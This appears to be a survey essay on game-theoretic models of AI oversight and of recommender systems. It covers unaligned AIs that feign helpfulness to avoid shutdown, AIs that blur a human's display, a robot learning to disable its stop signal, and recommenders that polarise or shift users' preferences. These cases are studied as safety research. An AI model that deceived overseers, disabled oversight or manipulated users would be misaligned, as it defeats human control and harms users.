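In their example, an AI is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with human preferences. The AI knows its own type, but its overseer doesn't. The AI chooses whether to help humans, and the overseer sees this choice before deciding whether to shut the AI down. Helping is worth 1 to an aligned AI and -1 to an unaligned one, and not helping is worth the reverse. Either type gets 10 if it stays on and -10 if it doesn't. The overseer gets 1 for keeping an aligned AI on or shutting down an unaligned one, and -1 otherwise.

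If each type did what it liked, the overseer could shut down every AI that didn't help and get 1 each time. But an unaligned AI gets 9 by helping and staying on, and -9 by refusing and being shut down. In the equilibrium that Ward and colleagues describe, both types therefore help, and she leaves both running. She sees the action perfectly but can't infer the type from it, and she gets 0 on average. If she could see the type, she would shut down the unaligned AI, so this counts as an incentive to deceive under the definition.

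Ward and colleagues prove that nobody can have an incentive to deceive a person about something that person observes. If the overseer can see the type, the incentive disappears even though the order of moves stays the same. Reversing the order also removes the incentive, because an AI that acts after she decides has no reason to pretend. But she then has to decide without evidence, so she still earns 0.

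The example is also limited because the help itself is worth nothing to the overseer. Suppose instead that each act of help is worth 4 to her.

| | Her average payoff if help is worth 0 | Her average payoff if help is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| AI moves first, type hidden | 0 | 4 |
| AI moves first, she sees the type | 1 | 3 |
| Human moves first, type hidden | 0 | 2 |

When the AI's help is valuable, the overseer does best if she can't see whether the AI is aligned. An unaligned AI then has to keep helping to avoid shutdown. If she could see its type, it would gain nothing by pretending. Both the order of moves and the information matter in this version. The theorem that more precise observations can't reduce the payoff doesn't apply, because the overseer and the AI have different payoffs.

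The definition is deliberately broad and doesn't refer to beliefs or intentions, which Ward and colleagues think are hard to attribute to artificial agents. It also covers an AI that misleads someone as a side effect of pursuing accurate predictions, and one that denies a person access to information it doesn't have itself. Its breadth sets a high standard for safety-critical uses, but an AI can have an incentive to deceive in this sense without planning to mislead anyone.

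An AI may also directly change what the human sees, without reporting anything. Garber and colleagues describe a 2024 result by Emmons and colleagues that partial observability can encourage an AI to tamper with a human's observations even when the two share a payoff. The game Garber and colleagues study has a similar case, in which the human ignores what a request implies and judges the action only by what she sees.

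| | AI sees A | AI sees B |
|---|---|---|
| Human sees 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Human sees 2 | 2 | -3 |
| Human sees 3 | -4 | -4 |

All six cases are equally likely. If this human can tell the three rows apart, she allows the action only in row 1, because row 2 is worth -0.5 on average. The AI always asks, and the pair earns 2/6, or 1/3. If her display no longer distinguishes row 1 from row 2, she allows the action in both, because together they average 0.25. The AI then asks when it sees A and switches itself off when it sees B, and the pair earns (1 + 2)/6, or 1/2. An AI that controlled the display would therefore gain by blurring it, and in this case the human would gain equally.

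The benefit of interfering depends on her mistake. If she knew that the AI asks only when it sees A, she could allow the action in rows 1 and 2 with the full display and earn the same 1/2. So if she learned to interpret the AI's requests, its reason to interfere could disappear, and she would still have the information when the AI is wrong.

### When neither sees the other's move

In the models discussed so far, the human answers after the AI asks. In Overman and Bayati's Oversight Game, the two choose at the same time, so neither sees the other's choice first. The AI chooses to play (act on its own) or ask, and the human chooses to trust or oversee. The AI's action goes ahead unless the AI asks and the human oversees.

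This creates a coordination problem, as a single step of their gridworld shows. The pair loses 50 for entering lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Suppose the agent is about to enter lava, a correction would prevent it, and later steps don't matter.

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| AI plays | -50 | -50.1 |
| AI asks | -50.1 | -0.2 |

Asking and overseeing is an equilibrium, but so is playing and trusting. If the human is going to trust, asking only lowers the AI's payoff, and if the AI is going to play, overseeing only lowers the human's. In this game, the two end up asking and overseeing if either side can see the other's move before choosing its own, and it doesn't matter which side. If the human sees the AI's request before she decides, she oversees, so the AI asks. If the AI sees that she is overseeing, it asks, so she oversees.

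Overman and Bayati prove that if some joint policy never takes an unsafe action, then the safe joint policy with the least oversight is stable, meaning neither side can reduce the cost of oversight by changing only its own policy while keeping the pair safe. They don't claim that every equilibrium is safe. If each correction reduces task performance by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε/(1 - γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before it.

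Their guarantee about autonomy depends on how payoffs divide in a game with a shared potential. The AI's expected payoff is the potential plus a part that only the human's policy affects, and the human's is the potential plus a part that only the AI's policy affects. If the AI gains by playing instead of asking, the potential must have risen, because the AI can't change the other part of its payoff. The human then can't lose, provided that her separate part doesn't fall when the AI stops asking. This proviso is the precise version of the condition that asking be a burden, so the guarantee doesn't cover a human who benefits from the requests themselves.

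The guarantee weakens quickly when payoffs differ. If each side's reward at every step can differ from a common reward by up to κ, the human may lose up to 4κ/(1 - γ) when the AI gains from autonomy. With γ at 0.99, the maximum loss is 400κ.

In both experiments, the players learned to coordinate despite the unsafe equilibrium. In the gridworld, the share of runs with a violation fell from about 15% to zero. In the test with software tools, the AI asked at 99.4% of risky points and 3.9% of safe ones, and the language model playing the human oversaw at 99.8% and 2.7%. The two models trained together on the same reward, so they had many chances to learn each other's habits.

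The simultaneous game fits cases where a reviewer decides in advance how closely to watch and the AI doesn't know her decision. For example, a developer may set her coding assistant's requests to be approved automatically for the afternoon. The game is simultaneous if the assistant can't read that setting and human-first if it can. If the tool instead stops and waits for her to click "approve", the order is AI-first. The model excludes reviewers who interrupt actions the AI didn't ask about. Overman and Bayati chose this to represent cases where forcing an intervention is impractical or impossible, so safety depends on the AI's willingness to ask.

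Their game has no private information, but in Tong's warehouse game both the robot and the operator have some, and an operator who can't see the hazard may not act on the robot's request. A safety-minded operator values a safe grasp at 430 and a hazardous one at -840. She thinks there is a 30% chance of a hazard, so she expects 0.7 × 430 - 0.3 × 840 = 49 from letting the robot proceed and prefers to do so. She would oversee only if she put the chance above 430/1270, or about 34%.

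Now suppose the robot knows the grasp is hazardous. If the operator treats a request as routine, she will approve it, so the robot would lose 100 by asking and gain nothing. It goes ahead without asking, and the stack probably topples. The robot knew of the danger and the operator would have wanted to stop the grasp, but neither had a reason to act differently given the other's rule.

If the robot and its overseer both understand that the robot asks only when there is a hazard, a request raises her estimate of the danger from 30% to 100%, and she stops the grasp. This gives the robot a reason to ask. If it assigns a 50% chance to her being safety-minded, asking in hazardous cases gains 0.5 × 840 - 100 = 320, or 96 on average across all cases. Her prior estimate of the danger no longer affects whether the robot should ask. Displaying the request in an interface isn't enough, because she also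 has to know under what conditions the robot asks.

Tong describes two ways for the operator to learn this over repeated rounds. The first is through accidents. In the example, a safe grasp never drops anything and a hazardous one does 90% of the time, so a single accident reveals the hazard, but only after the damage is done. The second is for the robot to ask even though it expects her to approve this time, so that she becomes more cautious in the next round.

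The second method loses 100 immediately and brings its benefit a round later. It is better than never asking if the probability that she is safety-minded exceeds the one-round threshold of 12% divided by γ, or about 13% if γ is 0.9. Tong leaves open whether it is better than waiting for an accident and then overseeing. The calculation assumes that the robot asks only when there is a hazard. If it asked about everything, she would learn nothing from a request and would go back to approving the grasp.

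## Is the human a fixed responder or a player who adapts?

To apply the control and response tests to an AI system and a human together, an analyst has to treat the human as a chance node with fixed responses. The analyst can then read the AI's incentives off the diagram, but researchers who expect people to revise their responses can draw the same arrows and reach different conclusions.

In the recommender game, the recommender gains 3 from narrow browsing and 1 from a plain post, and it gets a total of 1 when the user moves first. If it adopted a rule of answering broad browsing with a sensational post, it would get 0 from a user who kept browsing broadly, but 4 from one who learned the rule and browsed narrowly. Because the user browses before the recommender posts, it can influence her choice only through a rule she has learned.

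### Drawing decision rules as nodes

Hammond and colleagues' mechanised games represent this kind of influence in the diagram. Every ordinary node has a companion node, called its mechanism, which determines how the ordinary node depends on its parents. The mechanism of a decision is its decision rule, and the mechanism of a chance node is its set of probabilities. Arrows between mechanisms show which decision rules adapt to which other mechanisms and, unlike ordinary arrows, may form cycles.

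*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) illustrates adaptation with a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares and goes left or right to look for cheese. The floor is icy, so the mouse slips the wrong way 25% of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Heading right finds the cheese 70% of the time. If the ice changed so that the mouse slipped 75% of the time, heading right would work only 30% of the time, and a mouse that had learned about the change would head left. The paper's causal graph therefore has an arrow from the mechanism for slipping to the mouse's decision rule. If an experimenter instead moved the mouse once, without warning, its position would change but its rule would not.

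Kenton and colleagues use this difference to define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its behaviour if its actions affected the world in a different way. By this definition, we can settle by experiment whether a human belongs in the diagram as a decision node or a chance node. We change what follows from her choices, let her find out, and see whether she chooses differently. People usually do, though Kenton and colleagues remark that humans can be almost perfect agents in some settings and as easy to manipulate as tools in others. The result also depends on how much time is allowed for adapting. If a heater starts cooling the room, its thermostat won't adapt, but the engineers who design the next thermostat will. Similarly, a user may respond by habit during an evening of scrolling but change her habits over a year.

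For two decisions, Koller and Milch's relevance test determines which side's decision rule adapts to the other's. If the follower sees the leader's move exactly and neither side has private information, only the leader's rule adapts to the other's. If neither side sees the other's move, each rule adapts to the other.

Kenton and colleagues conclude that the graph tests can be trusted only when no arrow enters the mechanism of any node except a decision. An analyst who draws the human as a chance node therefore assumes that no arrow enters her rule. This assumption is reasonable in the AI-first order, because her best reply to each post is the same whatever rule the recommender follows. It can be false in the human-first order, as the example of the recommender's new rule showed. So the most reassuring result from the graph tests, that an AI which moves second has no reason to influence the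 human, also depends most on the human not adapting.

The mechanised graph also shows an indirect path that the control test misses in the actor-critic system. Arrows run from the mechanism of the state to the critic's rule and from the critic's rule to the actor's rule, but none runs directly from the state's mechanism to the actor's rule.

Kenton and colleagues also give a procedure for finding the agents in a system by experiment, but it works only if each agent's decisions and payoffs are separate from everyone else's. This matters for the off-switch game because when a human and a robot share a payoff, as in the CIRL framework, the procedure assigns all their decisions to a single agent.

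### Rewarding predicted clicks

In 2021, Everitt and colleagues suggested removing a recommender's incentive to shift a user's opinions by rewarding it for clicks predicted from a model of the user's original opinions.

Kenton and colleagues object that this depends on where the predictions come from. In an invented example, plain posts bring 2 clicks a day from a user and sensational posts bring 1.5, as long as her opinions stay the same. But a run of sensational posts changes her opinions, and she then makes one extra click a day. A predictor trained on ordinary past data will therefore predict 2.5 clicks a day for sensational posts, and the system, which optimises the prediction, will choose them. If such posts stopped swaying people, later data would show 1.5 clicks, the retrained predictor would predict 1.5, and the system would switch to plain posts. The system's behaviour adapts to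 how its posts change people, although its payoff never depends on a real click. In the mechanised graph, this is a path from the mechanism of the user's later opinions, through the mechanism of the predicted clicks, to the system's decision rule.

If the company instead trains the predictor only on clicks that users made before their opinions had time to change, the predictor gives 2 clicks for plain posts and 1.5 for sensational ones, and the system chooses plain posts. The ordinary diagram is identical for both predictors. Kenton and colleagues think that the 2021 proposal was probably meant to use a predictor like the second, but that nobody could tell this from the diagram.

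Everitt worked on both papers, so he is partly correcting his own earlier claim. He and his colleagues later added a condition to the single-decision test, that no other rule adapts. This narrows the dispute to a question of fact about the training data, but it doesn't settle whether users are safe. If the company trained the first predictor once and never updated it, the system would no longer adapt to how today's users react, but it would still choose sensational posts because they get 2.5 clicks in the old data.

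### Leaving opinions out of the reward

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, give a procedure for what the 2021 proposal left open. They call part of the world "delicate" if designers find it hard to write a reward for it and an agent that deliberately acts on it could easily do harm. A person's political beliefs are an example, because designers may be unable to rank beliefs from better to worse, or may think it wrong to build such a ranking into a product. Farquhar and colleagues therefore train the agent on the part of its effect that doesn't pass through beliefs, instead of trying to reward the right beliefs.

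For a single step, the agent's score for an action a is

score(a) = U(a, Z(ā)),

where U is the payoff, ā is a default action, and Z(ā) is the value that the delicate variable would have taken after the default. With the click numbers above and plain posts as the default, the score is 2 for plain posts and 1.5 for sensational ones. In the recommender game, we can treat the user's browsing as the delicate variable. After the default plain post she browses broadly, so a plain post scores 1 and a sensational one scores 0. The formal definition of an instrumental control incentive relies on the same kind of comparison, and here it becomes the training signal. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate variable.

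The choice of default can change the result. In the version of the game where the recommender gets 5 for a sensational post when the user browses narrowly, it still chooses the plain post if the default is plain. With a sensational default, the calculation assumes narrow browsing throughout, so the sensational post scores 5 and the plain one scores 4. A company that used its current feed as the default could lock in whatever that feed was already doing to its users. Farquhar and colleagues recommend a default policy that the designers trust. If the designers can't simulate one, they can assume a natural course for people's opinions or freeze opinions at their starting point. Freezing them gives the safer reading of the predicted-click proposal.

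The estimate of Z(ā) must not depend on anything the agent's action affects. Kenton and colleagues list this method among those their objection puts in doubt, and the objection applies to this requirement. If designers learn how opinions "naturally" develop from users whom the recommender has been steering for years, the agent's influence affects its own score. Experiments alone can't identify these effects beyond a single time step, so designers need a simulation or further assumptions about the users.

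In one experiment, an agent tries to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 and a short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path. Ordinary training produces an agent that pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent scored as if the person always stays on the path takes the long one. If the person slips into the river at random, though, this agent takes the short path. It responds to the delicate variable, here the person's position, without trying to change it, which is often what people want from a system that should adapt to its users.

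The second experiment uses a simulated population of recommenders, with ten types of user and ten types of article. Users become more interested in whatever topics they see, and they visit more often when the recommendations are good. Farquhar and colleagues treated interests as delicate and loyalty as something the recommender could try to influence. All three ways of setting the default slowed the drift in users' interests compared with ordinary training, with no meaningful loss of accuracy. Interests still drifted, though, and did so to some extent even when the recommendations were random. An accurate recommender often shows people the same topics, and in this simulation that alone changes their interests.

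Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing a system's incentive to influence a delicate variable makes the system safe only if the variable is also "stable", meaning that actions not aimed at it rarely do harm. They regard proving stability as an open problem. The simulated users in the experiment follow a fixed rule for how their interests change, so the experiment can't show what happens when people notice what a feed is doing and change how they use it.

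### When the user sometimes misreads the post

In the AI-first order, treating the user as a fixed responder was reasonable because she saw the post accurately. Suppose she instead misreads it one time in ten, perhaps because she judges by the headline. The chance that a plain-looking post is actually sensational now depends on how often the recommender shows sensational posts, so her rule has to adapt to the recommender's, which in turn depends on hers.

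Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, found that even slight noise of this kind eliminates the advantage of moving first. We can check this in the recommender game by looking for equilibria in which neither side randomises. If the recommender always shows a sensational post, the user knows this and browses narrowly whatever she thinks she saw, so the recommender would get 4 instead of 3 by switching to a plain post. If it always shows a plain post, she browses broadly and treats any sensational-looking post as a misreading, so the recommender gains nothing by switching. The only pure equilibrium is therefore a plain post and broad browsing, with payoffs of (1, 3), which is also the outcome when neither side sees the other's choice.

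van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, reply that Bagwell's conclusion depends on leaving out equilibria in which players randomise. The noisy game also has a mixed equilibrium that comes close to leader-follower play when the noise is small.

In the recommender game, the user gains 1 by browsing narrowly if the post is sensational and loses 1 if it is plain, so she browses narrowly when she thinks the post is more likely sensational than plain. Let q be the probability that the recommender shows a sensational post. The probability that a post is sensational but looks plain to her is 0.1q, and the probability that it is plain and looks plain is 0.9(1 - q). These are equal when q is 0.9, so at that value she is indifferent about how she browses after seeing a plain-looking post. After seeing a sensational-looking one, she is about 99% sure that it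 is sensational, so she browses narrowly.

The recommender must also be willing to randomise, so sensational and plain posts must give it the same payoff. Let y be the probability that the user browses narrowly after a plain-looking post. A sensational post gives the recommender 3 × (0.9 + 0.1y), and a plain one gives it 1 + 3 × (0.1 + 0.9y). These are equal when 2.4y = 1.4, so y is 7/12. The recommender then gets 2.875 and the user gets 1.1. There is one more equilibrium, close to simultaneous play.

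| Chance of a sensational post | Chance of narrow browsing after a sensational-looking post | Chance of narrow browsing after a plain-looking post | Payoffs (recommender, user) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1, 3 |
| 0.1 | 5/12 | 0 | 1.125, 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 7/12 | 2.875, 1.1 |

If the error rate is ε, the recommender's payoff in the last equilibrium is 3 - ε/(1 - 2ε), so a 1% error rate reduces it only to about 2.99. If she misreads more than a third of posts, the two mixed equilibria disappear and only the first row remains. This limit depends on how much the leader gains from influencing the follower. In Bagwell's own example, the follower's response is worth twice what the leader gives up to get it, compared with three times here. Turocy (2016), in *Finding all equilibria of a two-player game*, computed every equilibrium of that example and found that the one close to leader-follower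 play exists only if the follower misreads the leader's move at most 25% of the time.

The control test has the same result for all three rows, because a directed path still runs from the post, through what the user thinks she saw, to her browsing and the recommender's payoff. In the first row, she ignores what she saw, so the recommender can't influence her by choosing a different post, but in the last row it can and does. Which of these happens depends on what each side expects of the other.

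The mixed equilibrium is awkward because it requires the user to randomise at exactly the right rate, though she gains nothing by doing so. As the error rate shrinks to zero, the probability that she browses narrowly after a plain-looking post rises towards two-thirds, although with perfect sight she would never do this. Van Damme and Hurkens defend the mixed equilibrium with a theory of how rational players choose among equilibria. By contrast, Schlag and Oechssler (2000), in *Does Noise Undermine the First-Mover Advantage?*, modelled players who learn or evolve, and almost all the dynamics they tried allow the outcome without a first-mover advantage.

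Huck and Müller (1998), in *Perfect versus imperfect observability*, tested the dispute on economics students in Berlin. A leader chose between two actions, one of which paid off only if the follower responded to it, as the sensational post does. The follower then received a signal about the leader's choice. The number of leaders who chose this action rose from 13 of 20 in the first round to 19 of 20 in the fifth when the signal had a 1% chance of being wrong, and from 7 to 14 when the chance was 10%. Bagwell's prediction was that leaders would abandon the action.

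The followers didn't play the mixed equilibrium either. In the 10% version, it requires them to respond as if the leader had made the riskier choice in 3 of every 8 cases where the signal showed the other choice. They did so in 7 of 48, and mostly trusted the signal. In the recommender game, that mistake would lose the user little. If the recommender always shows sensational posts, a user who trusts what she sees gets 0.9 on average, compared with 1 if she always browses narrowly. Against such a user, the recommender gets 2.7 from a sensational post and 1.3 from a plain one, so it chooses the sensational post every time. The AI-first prediction therefore seems to hold under a little noise, for a reason that neither theory gives. However, the students learned the leader's real choice after every round, while people who misread a post or an AI's summary often never find out.

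People also skip reading because it takes effort. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, if observing the leader's action lowers the follower's payoff even slightly, the equilibrium payoffs are the same as if she couldn't observe it. In the recommender game, this is only one of the possible outcomes. If looking properly at a post lowers the user's payoff by 0.1, there is also an equilibrium in which the recommender shows sensational posts 90% of the time, and the user looks at one post in three and browses narrowly when she hasn't looked. The recommender then gets 3, the same as when the user sees everything.

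### The slower learner leads

So far the players have reasoned their way to an equilibrium, but real recommenders and users mostly learn from experience. An AI is commonly trained as if the other players were part of its environment. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) points out that this is exactly right when the others keep their behaviour fixed and fails when they are learning too. Between these extremes, much depends on who updates faster.

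Suppose the recommender and the user play every day, and neither sees the other's choice until the day is over. The recommender retrains every night, while the user changes her habits once a month. A plain post gives the recommender a higher payoff whether she browses broadly or narrowly, so it soon shows plain posts. She then gets 3 a day in a month of broad browsing and 2 a day in a month of narrow browsing, so she settles on broad browsing. The payoffs are (1, 3), as in the human-first order.

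Suppose the recommender's designers change its posting policy once a quarter, while the user adjusts within days. If the recommender posts plainly for a quarter, she browses broadly and it gets 1 a day. If it posts sensationally, she soon browses narrowly and it gets 3. The designers keep the sensational posts, and the payoffs are (3, 1), as in the AI-first order. This holds even if the user moves first each day, picking her browsing mode before any post appears, because she is still adapting to a policy that is fixed for the quarter. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic et al., 2021) makes the general argument in the context of institutions that classify people who then adapt to the classifier.

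To lead, the slower side must also judge its options by what happens after the other side has adapted. If the recommender's designers compare the two policies in a one-day trial on users who are used to plain posts, the sensational posts earn 0 and the plain ones earn 1, so the designers drop the sensational posts. In a trial that lasts a quarter, the sensational posts earn 3 and the plain ones earn 1, so the designers keep the sensational posts. The length of a company's experiments can therefore decide whether its system acts on the user's fixed response or on her adapted one. If both sides update at about the same speed, neither calculation is reliable. Garrido-Merchán's survey covers impossibility results for this case, which show that players who learn without using each other's payoffs have no general guarantee of reaching a Nash equilibrium.

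### Training an AI that people override

A human overseer can also intervene while an AI system is still learning. In *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, Langlois and Everitt (2021) study a setting in which the AI chooses an action and a supervisor, or something else, may replace it before it takes effect. This is the AI-first order, repeated many times. Langlois and Everitt describe the supervisor by a function that gives the probability of each action being carried out, given the situation and the AI's policy, and ask whether the trained policy depends on that function.

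If it does, the AI may learn to get around the supervisor. It may steer towards situations where she interferes less, for example by hiding or disabling an off switch. Or it may change its policy to one that looks acceptable to her. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which the AI learned to produce inputs that fooled an automatic filter on its actions.

Whether this happens depends on the training method. Suppose a delivery robot can cross a busy room for a payoff of 10, but its supervisor stops it half the time, leaving it with 0. Before entering, it can disable the stop signal, which lowers its payoff by 1. The numbers are invented, but the three training methods are standard.

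| What the training method optimises | Value of leaving the signal alone | Value of disabling it | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total reward received, as in evolution strategies | 5 | 9 | disables it |
| The best action the robot could choose next, as in Q-learning | 10 | 9 | leaves it alone |
| The action actually carried out next, as in one version of Sarsa | 5 | 9 | disables it |

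Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's value in each situation. When the supervisor stops the robot, Q-learning credits the result to stopping, since that is the action that took place, and its estimate for crossing the room stays at 10. It then values entering the room by the best action available there. Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning aims at the policy that would be optimal if nobody ever intervened. A second version of Sarsa, which looks ahead to the action the robot would have chosen, has the same property. Both versions of Sarsa learn from their own current policy, but only the second has this property, so learning from one's own policy is not the dividing line that earlier researchers had suggested.

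Langlois and Everitt drew an arrow from the supervisor's function into the AI's policy, which a reader could take to mean that the AI sees each intervention before it acts. Kenton and colleagues later redrew the diagram for this setting in mechanised form. In their version, the AI sees only the situation, and the arrow runs from the supervisor's rule to the AI's rule. Q-learning removes that arrow's effect on what the AI learns.

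This gives Q-learning an advantage over the recommender designs when the human adapts. The proof allows any function for the supervisor, including one that inspects the AI's policy and responds to it. She can become stricter or more relaxed as she gets to know the robot without changing the policy that Q-learning aims at. But the robot must sometimes carry out each action to learn its value, so if the supervisor always stops it at the door, it can't estimate the value of crossing the room.

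The protection also has a drawback. Langlois and Everitt treat damage to a robot's own motors as another way the action it carries out can differ from the action it chose. A robot that ignores every such difference will not learn to avoid breaking itself or to recognize its supervisor's interruptions as a sign that it is doing something wrong.

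## Do recommenders change their users, and do users steer recommenders?

A recommender and its user take turns. The system shows a post, the user clicks on it or scrolls past, and the system uses that reaction to choose the next post. Each sees the other's last move, so each could try to influence the other's next one. *A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (Sharma, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two experiments on this loop. An auditor can measure the system's influence on users by changing the recommendations and recording how users react, or measure a user's influence on the system by changing her reactions and recording how her recommendations change.

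A recommender can affect its users even if its objective doesn't reward the effect. For example, a feed that lists friends' posts by date may change a user's opinions. An objective can also reward an effect that training never selected the system for. A company may reward its feed for keeping people coming back for years, but the training data may be too sparse to link a post to what a user does a year later.

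*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) uses separate terms for the last two claims. Manipulation of the user is "learnable" if changing her preferences would raise the system's reward, so learnability is a case of an instrumental control incentive. A trained system "exploits" this manipulation if it makes at least one recommendation that the same training would not have produced with users whose preferences posts couldn't change.

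### Training on simulated users

The early evidence came from simulations. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a system recommends 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and gets a reward of 1 for each click. A "strong left" user starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for each of the other two sources. The other four users range from moderate left to strong right. The system sees only how many articles it has shown from each source and how many of those the user clicked on.

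The simulation includes one way to change a user. Each article from the opposing side makes her more likely to click on articles from her own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views on social media can polarise people, and they say their version is greatly simplified.

A system might use this to get more clicks overall. Suppose each right-wing article raises the strong left user's chance of clicking on left-wing articles by a tenth (an invented figure). If the system shows her 30 left-wing articles, it gets 12 clicks on average. If it shows her seven right-wing articles first, it gets only 0.7 clicks from them, but her chance of clicking on a left-wing article rises to 75%, so the remaining 23 articles bring the total to about 18. A system that optimises only the next click never shows her a right-wing article, because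 she has a 10% chance of clicking on it and a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing one. The first right-wing article loses 0.3 expected clicks and adds 0.04 to each later left-wing article, so on its own it increases total clicks only if at least eight more articles follow.

Kasirzadeh and Evans trained their system with Q-learning, and its policy for left-wing users had three phases. For roughly the first quarter of the sequence, it showed mostly centrist and left-wing articles, which revealed the user's leanings. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, and in the second half mainly left-wing ones. Right-wing users got the mirror image, and so did new users it had not seen in training. It did not do this to the centrist, because the rule doesn't affect centrists. This is close to the comparison in the definition of exploitation, so the simulation is good evidence of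 selection, though only in this small simulated setting.

The result also shows a limit of the protection that Langlois and Everitt proved for Q-learning. Q-learning ignores a supervisor's replacement of its actions, but the policy it learns still depends on how its actions change a user's opinions.

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the trained system with a cruder one that recommends at random for the first ten articles and then sticks to the source with the best record. The cruder system earned about as much. They find this worrying, because training kept converging on the polarising policy although a less manipulative one was nearly as good. But it also means a company in this position would lose little by giving up the polarising system.

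Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, simulated users whose tastes drift towards whatever they expect the feed to satisfy. They made users with certain tastes more predictable, so a recommender could get more engagement from people it had moved towards those tastes. They compared a "myopic" recommender, which optimises immediate engagement, with one that optimises long-term engagement. The table shows how the items users chose scored under three sets of preferences, averaged over 1,000 simulated runs.

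| Recommender | By the user's preferences at the time | By the preferences she started with | By the preferences she would have had with a random feed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | -0.08 | -1.09 |
| Long-term, with a penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got 31% more engagement than the myopic one, but the items it led people to choose had slightly negative value when judged by those people's original tastes. The myopic recommender moved users less far in the same direction, although its objective didn't reward this.

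The penalty in the last row gives equal weight to all three columns during training. The sum of the three scores rises from 6.33 to 16.05, which is partly expected because the system was optimising that sum. Engagement is about 30% lower than in the unpenalised system, a loss that a company would notice, though Carroll and colleagues describe it as slight.

Designers of a real system can't see users' preferences, so Carroll and colleagues also trained a model on 7,500 past sessions to infer simulated users' preferences from their choices, and trained recommenders against that model. The penalised recommender did almost as well this way, with a true total of 15.52. The model correctly ranked the unpenalised recommender lower, but estimated its total at 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. A company relying on such a model might therefore choose the right system but underestimate the harm the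 other would do.

In both simulations, the researchers decided in advance that posts could change people and how. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they chose a setting in which a system with a long-term objective would act on its incentive to manipulate, and that not every real setting is like that. Simulated users can show that a learning system will find a way to increase its reward by changing them, if one exists and the objective extends far enough into the future, but not whether real people change in the same way or by how much.

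### Changing the feeds of real users

The best evidence of an effect on real people comes from an experiment on X, formerly Twitter, that Germain Gauthier and colleagues published in *Nature* in February 2026. In 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to use either the algorithmic "For You" feed or a chronological feed of the accounts they followed for seven weeks. La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador* reports that 76% of participants were already using the algorithmic feed, and that over 85% said they kept to their assigned feed.

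According to The News Minute's *A few weeks of X's algorithm can make you more right-wing*, people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour, such as crime and immigration. They also became 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, positively. The algorithm increased the share of right-leaning posts by only 2.9 points.

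La Nación reports that neither switch in the experiment had a significant effect on party identification or "affective polarisation" (hostility towards the other party). People who went from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change in their opinions.

This last result fits an earlier experiment on Facebook during the 2020 US election. We Demain's *Algorithme de X* notes that when researchers working with Meta replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, engagement fell but political attitudes stayed the same. Both experiments found that turning the algorithm off did little to attitudes, although the X experiment is sometimes taken to contradict the Facebook one. The X experiment found an effect only when the algorithm was turned on.

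Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithmic feed led users to follow conservative activists, and they kept following them after the algorithm was turned off, so the activists' posts still appeared in their chronological feed. An experiment that turns an algorithm off therefore doesn't show what people would think if they had never used it.

In a 2025 experiment on X, which The News Minute also describes, researchers reordered people's feeds to reduce posts expressing antidemocratic attitudes and hostility between parties. People's feelings towards their political opponents shifted by more than 2 points on a 100-point scale, which the researchers equated with about three years of ordinary change. So changing the ranking can affect hostility between parties, although switching between X's own two feeds had no detectable effect on it.

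These experiments show that feeds affect users, but they provide less evidence about what the objective rewards. Engagement rose when people switched to X's algorithmic feed, but the posts could have suited them better, whether or not their opinions changed. The experiment also can't show that training selected the algorithm for its political effect. To test that, researchers would have to retrain the system on users whose opinions didn't change in response to posts and compare the results. Gauthier and colleagues couldn't do this because they worked without X's cooperation and could change only which feed each person saw. According to Mesazhi's *Studimi i fundit*, they caution that their findings don't necessarily prove that the algorithm aims to influence people politically.

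A study of the feeds of 715 American users of X, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, gives more direct evidence about rewards. 24matins' *X pousse les contenus qui provoquent la colère* (2026) reports that X's algorithm tends to promote posts that make people angry, and that reactions, especially replies, make those posts more visible. The pattern was stronger for Democrats. If a ranking favours posts that get replies, and anger prompts replies, then the ranking rewards making a user angry. But the reward depends on her reaction to today's post, so a myopic system would choose the same post. The finding doesn't show that making her permanently angrier would increase the system's reward, which is closer to what the simulated systems did.

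### Listeners who rate songs for the algorithm

When the user moves first, she may click to influence what the system shows her later, and her best choice depends on how she thinks the system learns.

In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), Cen, Ilyas and colleagues tested this with a music player they built. They recruited 750 people and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person listened to songs in two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart them. The player picked songs at random whatever the listener did, so any average difference between groups came from what the researchers had told them.

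Half of the participants heard that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. The other half heard that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, the researchers told a third of the participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, and another third that it would give more weight to listening time. The rest got no such information.

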